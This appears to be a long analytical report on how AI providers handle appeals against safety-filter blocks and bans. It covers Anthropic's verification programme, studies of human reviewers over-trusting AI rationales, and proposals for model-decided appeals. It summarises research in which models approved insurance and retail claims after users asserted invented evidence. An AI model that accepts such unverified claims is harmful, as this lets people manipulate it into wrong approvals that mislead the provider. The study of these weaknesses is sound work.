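Approved users can still be wrongly blocked, so Anthropic gives them a separate form for disputing blocks. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), the email that successful applicants received in September, lists two things to check first. Approval applies to only one account, so a user logged in to a personal workspace will still be blocked. The activity must also be outside the prohibited category, which includes ransomware and mass data theft.

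The second check is awkward if the filter has put the request in the wrong category. Suppose a hospital's security team asks for help restoring files that ransomware has encrypted, and the filter mislabels this as ransomware development. The email says that requests in that category will stay blocked whatever the user's status. It also says users can follow the same steps if they think the label is wrong, so the team can still use the form, but a hurried reader could easily stop reading too soon.

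Anthropic publishes the general factors behind its decisions on applications but describes no appeal against a rejection. A rejection can shut someone out of a whole kind of work for months, so it deserves a specific reason and a second look more than most blocks on a single request do. An applicant who is told "We could not confirm that your company exists" can respond with a registration document, but "Eligibility reflects a range of factors" gives them nothing specific to answer.

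Exemptions can also hide a filter's mistakes. When Anthropic approves a user, it stops blocking that user and learns that the person is trustworthy, but not whether the filter misclassified the request. The next person with the same harmless question is therefore blocked too. Brown Eyes got his name back in much the same way.

Appeals can't replace the verification programme either. An analyst who studies malware every day might need fifty appeals a week, and each reviewer would have to check again that the analyst works for a hospital. A provider therefore needs both routes, and a short question at the start of the form can direct users to the right one. Users who choose "The filter misread my request" go to a reviewer without having to prove who they are, while those who choose "My job requires this" go to the verification programme. If the reviewer finds that the rule does cover the request,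 the provider can explain this in its reply and offer verification.

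## Giving human reviewers the model's rationale

When a user chooses "The filter misread my request," a person needs to reread the request. The reviewer will see the prompt and the user's answer, and the provider has to decide whether to show the safeguard's rationale too. In a programming session with a hundred files, the rationale can help the reviewer quickly find the line that caused the block. It can also lead the reviewer to repeat the filter's mistake. Researchers call this overreliance, which means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong.

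### How Snapchat's moderators used explanations

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested explanations on people who moderate for a living. Twenty-five Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts from a public research dataset, most of them hate speech. They saw 800 posts in each of three displays:

- the post alone;
- the post with the text of the rule it supposedly broke;
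- the post with the important words marked and labelled, for example as the target of an insult or as a dehumanising comparison.

The order of the displays varied, and no moderator saw the same post twice. The researchers planted errors in the two displays with explanations. Ten percent of the posts in these displays broke no rule but were shown as violations, and another 10 percent broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation. The moderators knew they were being timed, and the researchers told them to judge the post regardless of what they thought of the explanation.

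Moderators spent an average of 18.14 seconds on a post. Marked passages saved 1.34 seconds of that, or 7.4 percent, after the researchers adjusted for post length and differences between moderators, whose averages without explanations ranged from under 7 seconds to 45. The rule text saved no time. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy.

| | Rule text | Marked passages |
|---|---|---|
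| Average change in time per post | None | 1.34 seconds faster |
| Moderators who became faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators who became slower | 28% | 12% |
| Said they used it consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Said they looked only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Said they ignored it | 12% | 8% |

In the survey afterwards, 84 percent of the moderators preferred the marked passages. People who apply a policy all day already know it, so they learn little from the text of a rule. A category such as "cyber harm" can help a user who has never read the policy, but a reviewer needs to know which words triggered the filter.

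How much time an AI provider would save depends on whether the saving grows with review time or stays fixed per appeal. The illustrative service's reviewers spend 50 hours a day on 500 appeals. Cutting that time by 7.4 percent would save almost four hours a day, while cutting 1.34 seconds per appeal would save 11 minutes.

The marked passages in this study were also better than a model could have produced. People wrote them, and the researchers edited the planted errors by hand to make them believable. The best published model at the time scored about 53 out of 100 at producing such explanations. Even though most of the marked passages were correct, some moderators complained about the mistakes and said they still had to read the whole post for context.

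The moderators were also making first decisions, with no objections to consider. The closest cases to an appeal were the 80 harmless posts in each display that appeared as violations. Accuracy on these posts did not change significantly either, so the explanations neither helped the moderators nor misled them much. This finding is a little uncertain because crowd workers supplied the "correct" answers, and they may know less about hate speech than the moderators do.

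### Whether rationales help reviewers catch errors

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well reviewers handle appeals. If 50 of 500 appeals are justified, a reviewer who upholds every block without reading the appeal will be right 90 percent of the time without correcting any of the 50 mistakes. The share of wrong decisions a reviewer catches is a more useful measure, and most experiments on AI advice report something close to it.

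Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. An AI model gave a verdict on each car and was right three quarters of the time. Half of the participants also saw the model's explanation. They followed correct verdicts 74.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.9 percent for participants who saw no explanation. They overrode wrong verdicts 37.7 percent of the time, compared with 40.0 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

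Suppose the illustrative service's reviewers behaved in the same way. Without rationales, they would reverse 20 of the 50 wrongful blocks and mistakenly release about 135 of the 450 correct ones. With rationales, they would reverse 19 and mistakenly release about 114. Professional reviewers ought to do much better than car buyers, but the pattern is still informative. The rationale mostly protects the provider against wrong reversals, which is useful when the blocked material is dangerous, but it does not help users who were wrongly blocked.

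Some participants in the car study also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the model was right equally often whether or not these verdicts agreed. Participants still treated agreement as proof that the model was right, and showing the separate verdicts reduced the share of the model's errors that they overrode from 41.9 to 35.8 percent. A provider that tells its reviewers that two filters flagged a request may likewise lead them to override fewer errors, even if both filters learned from the same examples and make the same mistakes.

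A more neutral tone does not seem to solve the problem. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw an AI prediction, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. The neutral ones led people to follow the AI more often, and the increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The extremely persuasive ones mainly slowed people down, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off. Participants were told after every answer whether they had been right, which appeal reviewers rarely are, but they still did not learn when to distrust an explanation.

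The form of the explanation may matter more. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. A written justification of the AI's verdict increased overreliance, but highlighting the relevant words did not. Neither improved accuracy significantly, and both took extra time, unlike the marked passages at Snapchat. The tutors rejected more of the wrong advice than the other participants did, but also more of the correct advice, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower, so a provider can't rely on expertise alone.

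Written explanations sometimes help people find mistakes. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with the help of an AI that got four in ten wrong. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5 percent of its errors, while people who also saw its explanation corrected 47.5 percent. In another experiment, which used visual puzzles, written explanations didn't help people correct more errors. This is probably because readers can check an argument about a logic question against the question line by line, but a written account of a visual pattern is hard to check.

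| Study | Task | Wrong advice rejected without a written rationale | With one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Used-car prices | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, trained tutors only | Quality of praise | 34.0% | 25.0% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Logic questions | 27.5% | 47.5% |

If a rationale helps mainly by making checking easier, it should help most when it cites evidence the reviewer would otherwise have to search for. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) tested an assistant that cites evidence in this way, using debt cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. In a default judgment, the court rules for the creditor because the debtor never responded, so nobody points out defects in the claim. The assistant gave a recommendation on each legal requirement, with a short explanation and quotations that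 software had located in the case files. Sixty-six law students reviewed 12 cases each, half of them with the assistant.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on an average requirement and took about a quarter less time. They saved the most time where they would otherwise have had to search many pages for a fact. They caught most of the assistant's errors but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on points that unaided students got right. The comparison was with students who had no assistant, so it does not separate the effect of the quotations from that of the recommendations.

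Even good evidence helps only if reviewers read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or ask for more research. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and the rest saw only the verdict and a percentage. The explanations did not significantly change how often people used correct or incorrect verdicts. But 83 percent of the people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who had one.

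Participants said they relied most on the documents. Some also found the explanations useful for spotting bad reasoning, because they could see where an explanation and a document disagreed. This suggests putting the evidence on the same screen as the rationale. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies that linked to outside pages, people followed the links only 10 to 28 percent of the time.

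### The pull of a quoted rule

A reviewer of an appeal also has to choose between two sides with unequal power. The provider wrote the policy and can quote it, while the user may never have read it. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of imbalance using real disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Fifty ordinary users of such platforms each made 70 judgements as moderators. The researchers made small changes to the disputes, such as adding a sentence claiming that a platform rule supported one side, and measured how the judgements shifted.

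When people had no AI suggestions, five kinds of change shifted their judgments towards the business: citing a rule, threatening consequences, offering compensation, using technical language, and writing more. Several of these helped the business even when the customer used them. In interviews, participants described technical terms as credible detail when a business used them, but as showing off when a customer did.

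Half of the participants also saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI but were written by the researchers, using the votes and reasons of Dianping's own crowd moderators. These suggestions weakened four of the five biases. One participant said the listed points of conflict made it possible to compare the two sides' logic "rather than being swayed by professional terms". But the suggestions made participants more influenced by a cited rule. In disputes where a rule was cited, support for the business was 8.3 percentage points higher than among participants without suggestions. Participants also showed a new bias towards whichever side had included a link, even though the links were empty.

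The study measured shifts in opinion, so it can't show how many disputes people got wrong. But it suggests a risk in the template for reasons, which includes the rule and the passage. A reviewer who sees an exact quotation from the policy may take it as proof that the policy applies. The display should therefore phrase the rule as a question ("Is this script an exploit, as the policy defines it?").

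### One appeal through three workflows

The order of review matters, as the example of the developer who asked for a patch and a script to test it shows. Suppose the filter's rationale is, "The user asks for a script that crashes a web server, which breaks the rule against writing exploits." The provider has tested this rationale and found it faithful. On the appeal form, the developer writes, "The published report on this flaw already contains the input that causes the crash. I need the script to check my patch."

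The reviewer reads the rationale first, then looks at the marked words "then write a script that triggers the crash", and sees that everything in the rationale is true. The script would crash a server. The reviewer upholds the block within a minute and never opens the report. The rationale misleads the reviewer because it omits the fact that should decide the case.

This is the fastest workflow, and the Los Angeles experiment supports it for long files full of facts that the reviewer can verify. In a programming session with a hundred files, a reviewer who starts without a pointer may never find the relevant passage. The experiments with cars, income and praise are evidence against it when the rationale is an argument that the reviewer has little means of checking.

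**The reviewer judges before seeing the rationale.** The reviewer first reads only the developer's message and the policy, and must record a provisional answer and their confidence in it. They notice that the script follows a patch for the same flaw and write "probably allowed, fairly sure". They then read the rationale, which includes a point they had underrated, that the script would also work on other people's servers. The reviewer now has two views to compare, but neither includes the published report, so the decision could go either way.

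Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's is called "cognitive forcing". According to Mishra and colleagues, earlier research found that it reduces overreliance but demands more effort. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles, then showed them the AI's answer, followed by its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent after people saw the answer and stayed about the same (48.8 percent) after they saw the explanation, although they became more confident. Everyone went through the steps in that order, so the experiment can't show that the order itself helped. The odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer were about 42 percent lower for each extra point of confidence people had in their own answer, on a five-point scale. Committing to an early judgement may therefore do little to keep hesitant reviewers from deferring to the model, though it may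 help confident ones.

Language models show a similar weakness. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a model corrected 21.6 percent of a filter's mistakes when it judged the messages without seeing the filter's labels, but only 11.3 percent when it saw them.

An independent judgement is hard to get in an appeal because the reviewer knows that the filter blocked the request. The provider could hide this by mixing in some requests that the filter allowed. The extra requests take time to review, and so does the provisional answer. If the provisional answer adds two minutes to each appeal, 500 appeals a day will need almost 17 more hours of reviewing.

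The reviewer sees the filter's rationale beside the developer's answer, with the request below. Both state that the script would crash a server, but they differ on whether it would give an attacker anything new. To settle that, the reviewer opens the linked report, finds the input that causes the crash and reverses the block. If the report had described the flaw without giving the input, the reviewer would have had a good reason to uphold the block.

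The best evidence for this arrangement comes from Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts and choose the law that each post broke. One group got a single AI recommendation with a rationale, and another got arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. When the AI was wrong, 74 percent of the group that saw both sides chose the right law, compared with 46 percent of the group that saw one recommendation. When the AI was right, the group that saw both sides did slightly worse (82.0 against 86.7 percent), though that difference may have been chance.

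The advantage was clearest when the AI was nearly right, such as when it cited the law on incitement for a post that was hate speech. People needed less help when the suggested law had nothing to do with the post. The same is probably true of blocked prompts. Any reviewer can see that a file conversion has nothing to do with biological weapons, but it is harder to judge whether a test script counts as an exploit, and a single confident rationale does the most harm in cases like that.

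In this experiment, an AI wrote the arguments on both sides, whereas in an appeal one side comes from a user who wants to win. The users who need help most may also write the weakest answers. Part of the benefit may have come from not selecting an option in advance, which a provider can easily copy by leaving "uphold" unticked. Seeing both sides also didn't make people more moderate. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, most people in both groups still chose a severe measure such as removal.

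When the AI was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with both sides and 204 with one recommendation. At that rate, 50 hours of reviewing would become 58. The extra time seems justified for ordinary appeals, since the user's answer is the one thing an audit of the same block would lack. For a ban, where a reviewer may have an hour, it makes sense to have the reviewer form a provisional judgement from the user's answer and the evidence before seeing the rationale. In a very long session, the provider can mark the passages from the start and hold back only the argument. The reviewer should also have to open any link before relying on it, given the empty links on Dianping.

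### The time and authority to disagree

A good display helps little if the reviewer has no time to read it. Staff at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes per default case to check more than a dozen requirements in some 55 pages. The research assistants who established the correct answers for Worledge and colleagues needed 14 minutes. The court had rejected none of a sample of 92 requests for judgment, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

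The law students had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist. They rejected the claim in 8 of 11 reviews involving such a defect without AI, and in 9 of 11 with the assistant. These numbers are small and come from different samples, and the unaided students also rejected 18 percent of the claims that had no such defect. But the gap between the court and the unaided students is much larger than the gap between students with and without AI. A provider with a limited budget might correct more wrongful blocks by giving reviewers a checklist and more time than by improving the rationale.

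When there are too many cases to review individually, people can decide in advance where to trust a model. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers chose keywords for which a toxicity filter seemed reliable. The filter then acted only on comments containing those words, and a larger share of the comments it flagged were toxic. Appeal reviewers could instead list situations in which a filter is usually wrong, such as when website files contain long encoded images. The provider could then run a second automatic check on requests blocked in those situations before anyone appeals. Attackers would soon learn to imitate these situations, so this approach is suitable only where the possible harm is modest.

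Reviewers also need permission to gather more information. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes real appeals by sellers on a large e-commerce platform. One reviewer screens each appeal, and a second re-examines the rejected ones and can overturn the decision. The second reviewers often overturned decisions because they had checked something the first had not, such as a supplier database or the authenticity of an invoice, rather than because they had reasoned better about the same material. An AI provider's reviewers would similarly need to be able to open the user's links, run the filter on an edited request and ask the user a question. If reviewers can only uphold or reverse a refusal, one who lacks a single fact will probably uphold it.

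*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, covers several studies in which judges often overrode AI recommendations. Judges can do this without asking a manager. An appeal reviewer who needs a supervisor's approval to reverse a block but not to uphold one has much less freedom in practice, and the law may not count such a review as human involvement.

However, frequent overriding does not prove that people are reviewing well. In the used-car experiment, people overrode correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice, partly because more of the advice was correct. One study in *Man and machine* found that the decisions of the better-performing judges were easier to predict from extra facts, such as aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. The better judges may have been the ones who used relevant information. Similarly, reversals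 in the e-commerce appeals tended to result from an additional check.

### Incentives to agree with the machine

A provider may blame a reviewer by name for releasing a harmful answer but will rarely blame one for leaving a wrongful block in place. If the provider also measures how often reviewers agree with the filter, or how many cases they close in an hour, the safest course for a reviewer is to uphold nearly every block. Heavy workloads add to the problem, since they impaired moderators' attention and judgement in research cited by Li and colleagues.

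Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions can help, depending on how the requirement is designed. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026), a study of baseball umpires whose calls players can challenge, cites research by Lerner and Tetlock in which accountability reduced bias under some conditions and amplified it under others. Requiring a paragraph of explanation to reverse a refusal but only one click to uphold it discourages reversals. The provider should ask for the same short answer either way, covering what the user claimed, what the reviewer checked, and what the check showed. A reviewer who upholds the block on the developer's script would then have to write about the published report, which would be hard to do without opening it.

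Software can check these answers. Kath and colleagues describe language models that search moderators' written decisions for vague criticism, misunderstandings of the content or an unprofessional tone. Such a model could catch a reviewer who pastes "violates policy" into every case. But if it used the filter's verdict as the correct answer, reviewers would soon learn that disagreeing gets them into trouble.

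The provider can test reviewers on a mix of blocks it already knows to be right or wrong, and judge their decisions on both kinds. In the illustrative service, ten such cases a day would take one hour. A reviewer who upholds all ten blocks has probably stopped reading the appeals.

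## Letting a model decide the appeal

If a provider's reviewers uphold nearly every block without reading the appeals, the provider might do better to use a language model, which would at least process every word. A model would also be cheaper. In the illustrative service, people spend 50 hours a day reviewing 500 appeals, and a more cautious filter, an easier appeal button and longer reviews could together raise that to 10,000 hours a day. A model can also answer in seconds, which could help the hospital analyst whose network is under attack.

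Automation also spares people from disturbing material. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use fewer outside moderators and more AI. According to eMarketer's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*, the company considers AI better suited to tasks such as repetitive reviews of graphic content. But under the approach described in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people still make the final decision when somebody appeals a disabled account.

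### What banned users report

Many banned ChatGPT users suspect that a machine decided their appeal. In *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, the user seeyoshirun, who writes adult romance, describes losing a paid account over an automated flag for child sexual abuse material. They say every character in a sexual scene was at least 22. They explained this in an appeal, and a rejection arrived 16 minutes after the email confirming the appeal.

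tanwe, in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, reports a ban for pasting job candidates' CVs into ChatGPT. The user recruits for cybersecurity jobs, so the CVs contained phrases such as "exploit development". The rejection used a sentence that tanwe had seen other users quote from unrelated cases. In *Account Deactivated by Glitched Fraud System Post-Incident* (2026), a developer says that the denial came in a message marked as "AI-assisted support".

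OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 states that appeals against account terminations "are reviewed by a human agent". When Madbaron insisted in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* that no human had looked at the case, OpenAI's staff replied that a specialised team had reviewed it manually. The company's current policy page, *Transparency & content moderation*, says that OpenAI "may reassess" a decision in light of new information, but doesn't specify who or what does so.

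Neither a fast reply nor a standard sentence proves that a model decided. Sixteen minutes is long enough for a person to read a few flagged passages, though not a long account history, and people also send template replies. But outsiders also can't confirm OpenAI's account. A provider could reduce suspicion by stating in each reply whether a person decided and what they examined.

In rvarella's thread, *Account Deactivated*, OpenAI's staff confirm that a known issue had incorrectly deactivated some accounts. Madbaron claims that after a mass suspension, users who had not appealed got their accounts back, but those who had already lost an appeal could not. OpenAI's staff replied that Madbaron's own ban came a day before that incident and that support could not reopen any final decision. Whether a person or a model decides appeals, a provider should reopen rejected ones when it discovers a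 fault that may have caused the bans.

### The same claim inside a request and after it

Users usually add something when they appeal. *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle these additions when nobody has verified them.

In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 reviewed an insurance claim for a stand mixer and twelve plates that broke when a kitchen cabinet fell. The insurer required proof of ownership or value, and its records showed none. The model denied the claim. The customer then said they had attached the original receipt, but they had attached nothing. The model approved the claim because "the customer has now supplied a store receipt". When the researchers put the same message into a new copy of the claim, the model denied the claim and called the mention of a receipt unverified.

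Yao and colleagues built 130 requests of this kind, covering retail and insurance claims, university administration and banking. Each lacked exactly one piece of evidence that the written criteria required, so every approval was a mistake. The model received the criteria, a fact sheet marked as verified, and the customer's words, marked as unverified.

In the main comparison, the researchers presented an invented fact, worded identically, either as a second note inside the request or in a separate message after a model turn that read only "Noted." They tested seven settings, each a model with its reasoning switched on or off, and used only requests that the model had denied at first. In six settings, the approval rate was 5 to 43 percentage points higher with the separate message.

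| Model and reasoning | Fact as the only note on a fresh request | Fact as a second note | Fact sent after "Noted." | Fact sent after a denial | After a denial, with a warning instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off | 39.2% | 52.4% | 74.5% | 85.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, off | 19.6% | 46.4% | 62.1% | 36.6% | 0.0% |
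| Claude Haiku 5.5, off | 8.6% | 18.5% | 28.4% | 44.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, on | 3.0% | 7.8% | 13.8% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini, off | 36.2% | 43.6% | 43.1% | 80.3% | 58.7% |
| Seed-2.0-Mini, on | 46.7% | 51.4% | 94.4% | 95.3% | 40.7% |

Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison and found the gap again in four settings. Haiku's gaps were in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The separate message had also carried a slightly different label ("Reply" instead of "Additional note"). With identical labels, the gap remained significant in three settings.

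Appeals without new facts rarely succeeded. A polite request to reconsider reversed at most 1.9 percent of denials, and an emotional plea at most 0.9 percent. This should reassure providers that worry about users pressuring a model into reversing its denials. But the experiment included only correct denials, so it can't show whether a plain request to look again would reverse a wrong one.

The gap may arise because a later message seems newer than the records, so the model treats "none on file" as out of date. The researchers tested this by adding a line saying someone had rechecked the records and found them unchanged. No significant gap then remained, except for Seed with reasoning on. The line also reduced approvals of fresh requests, so it did more than correct a misunderstanding about dates.

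### What a warning instruction costs

The warning in the table's last column told the model that everything the customer writes is unverified and added, "Never treat it as a fact; decide only on the verified fact sheet." It worked well for three of the four model families, but Seed still approved about half of the false claims.

Promising to consider new information could undo much of the warning's benefit. In one test, the model first told the user that any additional information would "be considered before a decision is made". DeepSeek without reasoning then approved 45.3 percent of the false claims despite the warning. Many services send polite acknowledgements like this, so a provider should keep them out of the text that a reviewing model receives.

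The warning also made Haiku less likely to approve requests supported by good evidence. When the fact sheet itself confirmed the missing item, the warning lowered approvals by Haiku without reasoning from 86.2 to 76.7 percent. When the confirmation arrived in the conversation as an "Update to the verified fact sheet", the warning lowered approvals by Haiku with reasoning from 97.0 to 75.0 percent. Some caution was justified in that case, since a customer could type the same heading. The warning did not reduce approvals of 15 plainly eligible requests.

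OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the one frontier model in the study, approved none of the 130 requests in any test. Yao and colleagues ran it only once per case, and it had helped to select the cases, which may make its results look better than they should. But it had labelled the 15 eligible requests as approvals during that selection, so it doesn't simply deny everything. Credulity may therefore be largely a weakness of smaller models, which a provider handling millions of requests will be tempted to use for appeals because they are cheap.

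### Why a better instruction is not enough

GPT-6.1-Sol was right to deny the claim for the mixer, since the criteria required proof. But a customer who had a receipt and only mentioned it would have received the same denial, and the models in the experiment could not ask to see the receipt.

Suppose 20 of the 50 justified appeals in the illustrative service depend on a fact outside the conversation, such as the user's employer, and another 100 users invent a similar fact. A model that accepts these claims will grant 20 appeals correctly and 100 wrongly, while one that dismisses them will grant none of the 120. A provider can change the instructions to make the model more or less accepting, but no instruction will separate the 20 from the 100 if both groups write the same sentence. If the model accepts the claims, more people will also learn to make them.

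Many appeals don't raise this problem, because the evidence is already in the file. A model can decode the text in *import_041.txt* and find a logo. It can also check whether tanwe's prompts contained CVs and a request to sort them. The hospital analyst is harder to help, because nothing in the prompt proves who is asking.

### Fresh files and outside checks

The easiest remedy is to give the model the appeal as a new request instead of continuing the old conversation. Yao and colleagues tried this by writing the appeal as a note on the new request and mentioning the earlier denial. Haiku with reasoning approved 1.7 percent of the false claims this way, compared with 22.4 percent when the claim followed the denial in the same conversation. The rate for DeepSeek without reasoning fell from 85.4 to 40.6 percent, which is still far too high. Using a new request reduces false approvals, but it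 adds no evidence that would help an honest user.

Whoever prepares the file also has to preserve the source of each statement. Kath and colleagues describe conversational agents that summarise the user's explanation for a human reviewer. This could help people who write poorly, but a summary that turns "the user says there is a receipt" into "there is a receipt" would repeat Haiku's mistake, and the reviewer might not notice.

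A better remedy is to check the claim. Yao and colleagues recommend that new evidence enter the fact sheet only after a system has confirmed it. Du and colleagues' system for e-commerce appeals shows how a model can work with such a rule. It uses past cases in which a second reviewer overturned a rejection, and records which checks led to the change. For a new appeal, it lists the checks that apply and searches for evidence for each one. If evidence for an essential check is missing, the system requests a specific item, such as the original purchase invoice, instead of deciding without it.

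A language model working alone agreed with the human experts on 70.8 percent of appeals. Requiring it to tie its checks to evidence and letting it request more information raised agreement to 87.5 percent, and the full system, which also used past cases, reached 95.8 percent. The test set seems to have had only about 25 appeals, so the last improvement is about two cases.

The results from live use are more convincing. The system agreed with the human reviewers on 132 of its first 136 appeals, and the reviewers reinstated all 47 sellers it recommended for reinstatement. In the other four appeals, it rejected one seller whom the reviewers reinstated and requested information from three whom they rejected. Agreement with reviewers doesn't prove that the system was right, but asking for a missing invoice gives an honest seller a chance to provide it, which a bare denial does not.

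An AI provider has fewer records to consult than a marketplace with invoices and a warehouse. It can read a published report on a software flaw, check whether an account belongs to a verification programme, or ask a user to place a code on a server they say they control. When an appeal depends on what somebody intends to do with an exploit, which the provider can't look up, a person has to weigh the risk or the user has to go through verification.

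### Whether a different model should review the block

Asking the same model to review its own refusal seems unwise, because models tend to favour their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how models ranked answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Concealing which model had written an answer made little difference, so a provider can't solve the problem by hiding which model issued the refusal.

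Switching to a related model may not solve it either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of favouritism in nine of 12 pairings between different models based on Qwen, an open-weight model family. The strength of the bias varies, as GPT-4o showed relatively little preference for its own output.

These experiments concern the quality of written answers. A written rationale has a style that the reviewing model could recognise, whereas a yes-or-no verdict on a prompt does not, so the bias may be stronger if the model reads the rationale. A model biased towards its own work can still be easy to talk out of it. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, models readily abandoned their own correct denials when a customer supplied a false fact.

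The stronger reason to use a different model is that it may make different mistakes. A filter trained to treat long encoded passages as malware will probably block the logo again, while a model trained differently might not. But *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that a platform's second review shares its policy, training and tooling with the original decision. If the written policy is wrong, two models that follow it will both be wrong. A provider should test any candidate model the way it tests its human reviewers, on blocks it already knows to be right or wrong.

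### A model that may grant but not reject

Under another arrangement, a model can reverse a block, but only a person can reject an appeal. GitHub, the software-hosting service, has a similar rule for its staff. The employee who made the original decision may grant the appeal, but if they are inclined to deny it, a different employee must review it independently.

The main benefit for users is that the clearest mistakes are corrected quickly, while nobody loses an appeal unless a person has considered it. This also suits EU law, which bars online platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means, although staff would still have to supervise the appeals the model grants.

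The time saved depends on how many of the appealed blocks are wrong. In the illustrative service, 50 of 500 daily appeals are justified. If a model grants 30 of those and wrongly grants nine others, people review the remaining 461, which takes 46 hours instead of 50. If 450 of the appeals were justified and the model granted 270 of them and one other, human review would take 23 hours. The arrangement is therefore better suited to a filter with a wide safety margin, whose blocks are mostly wrong, than to an accurate one.

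It also gives attackers a reviewer that can only help them. The provider therefore needs to limit repeat appeals and should let the model grant an appeal only on evidence in the file or in checked records. For biological weapons, where one wrong grant could do enormous harm, a person should approve the grants too. The model can still ask the user for missing items, as the system for seller appeals does, so the human reviewer receives a complete file.

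### Whether applying rules requires people to deliberate

Some researchers object to letting a model decide even if it makes fewer mistakes. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that moderation is a way for a community to govern itself. Moderators revise the rules as they discuss borderline cases and as the meanings of words change. A model that receives the rules as a prompt relies on past language, and volunteers who stop applying the rules gradually lose the knowledge they need to revise them. Neumann and colleagues add that a model can't take responsibility for its decisions, so it should only assist people or supplement their deliberation.

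This argument is strongest for communities that write their own rules. Users of a commercial AI model don't write its usage policy, and the provider's staff would not be deliberating on their behalf in the same sense. The company can also accept responsibility for its model's decisions, much as it does for an employee's. And human review doesn't guarantee deliberation, since reviewers often defer to a filter's decision.

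Still, the loss of knowledge would matter to an AI provider. Whether a script that tests a patch counts as an exploit depends partly on what the rule should mean, unlike whether a company logo is malware. A model could answer the question about the script the same way a thousand times without anyone at the company noticing that the rule needed an exception. A provider that automates appeals should therefore send disputed readings of a rule to the people who write it, along with some of the appeals that were easy for the model.

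## Measuring whether appeals correct errors

Whether people or models decide the appeals, a provider needs to know how many wrongful decisions remain in place afterwards. The appeal statistics that AI companies publish don't show this.

### What AI companies publish

Every six months, Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub, a public web page, how many accounts it has banned, how many banned users appealed and how many appeals succeeded. It reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The table's figures for late 2024 come from an earlier version of the page (Anthropic, 2025), and those for early 2025 come from a later update (Anthropic, 2025).

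| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

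The percentages are approximate because Anthropic rounds its counts and some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period. Anthropic doesn't explain on the page why bans rose almost eightfold in 2026. It also doesn't separate bans for dangerous requests from bans for using Claude in an unsupported country, although appeals against them require very different evidence.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests for user data and reports of child abuse material, but not for bans or appeals. It links to the company's EU reports, where the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the data is in separate spreadsheets and explains how OpenAI counts. The company classes a warning to a user as a suspension of the service, and counts two measures against the same item as two actions. An appeal rate based on these totals would probably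 look low, since few people appeal a warning.

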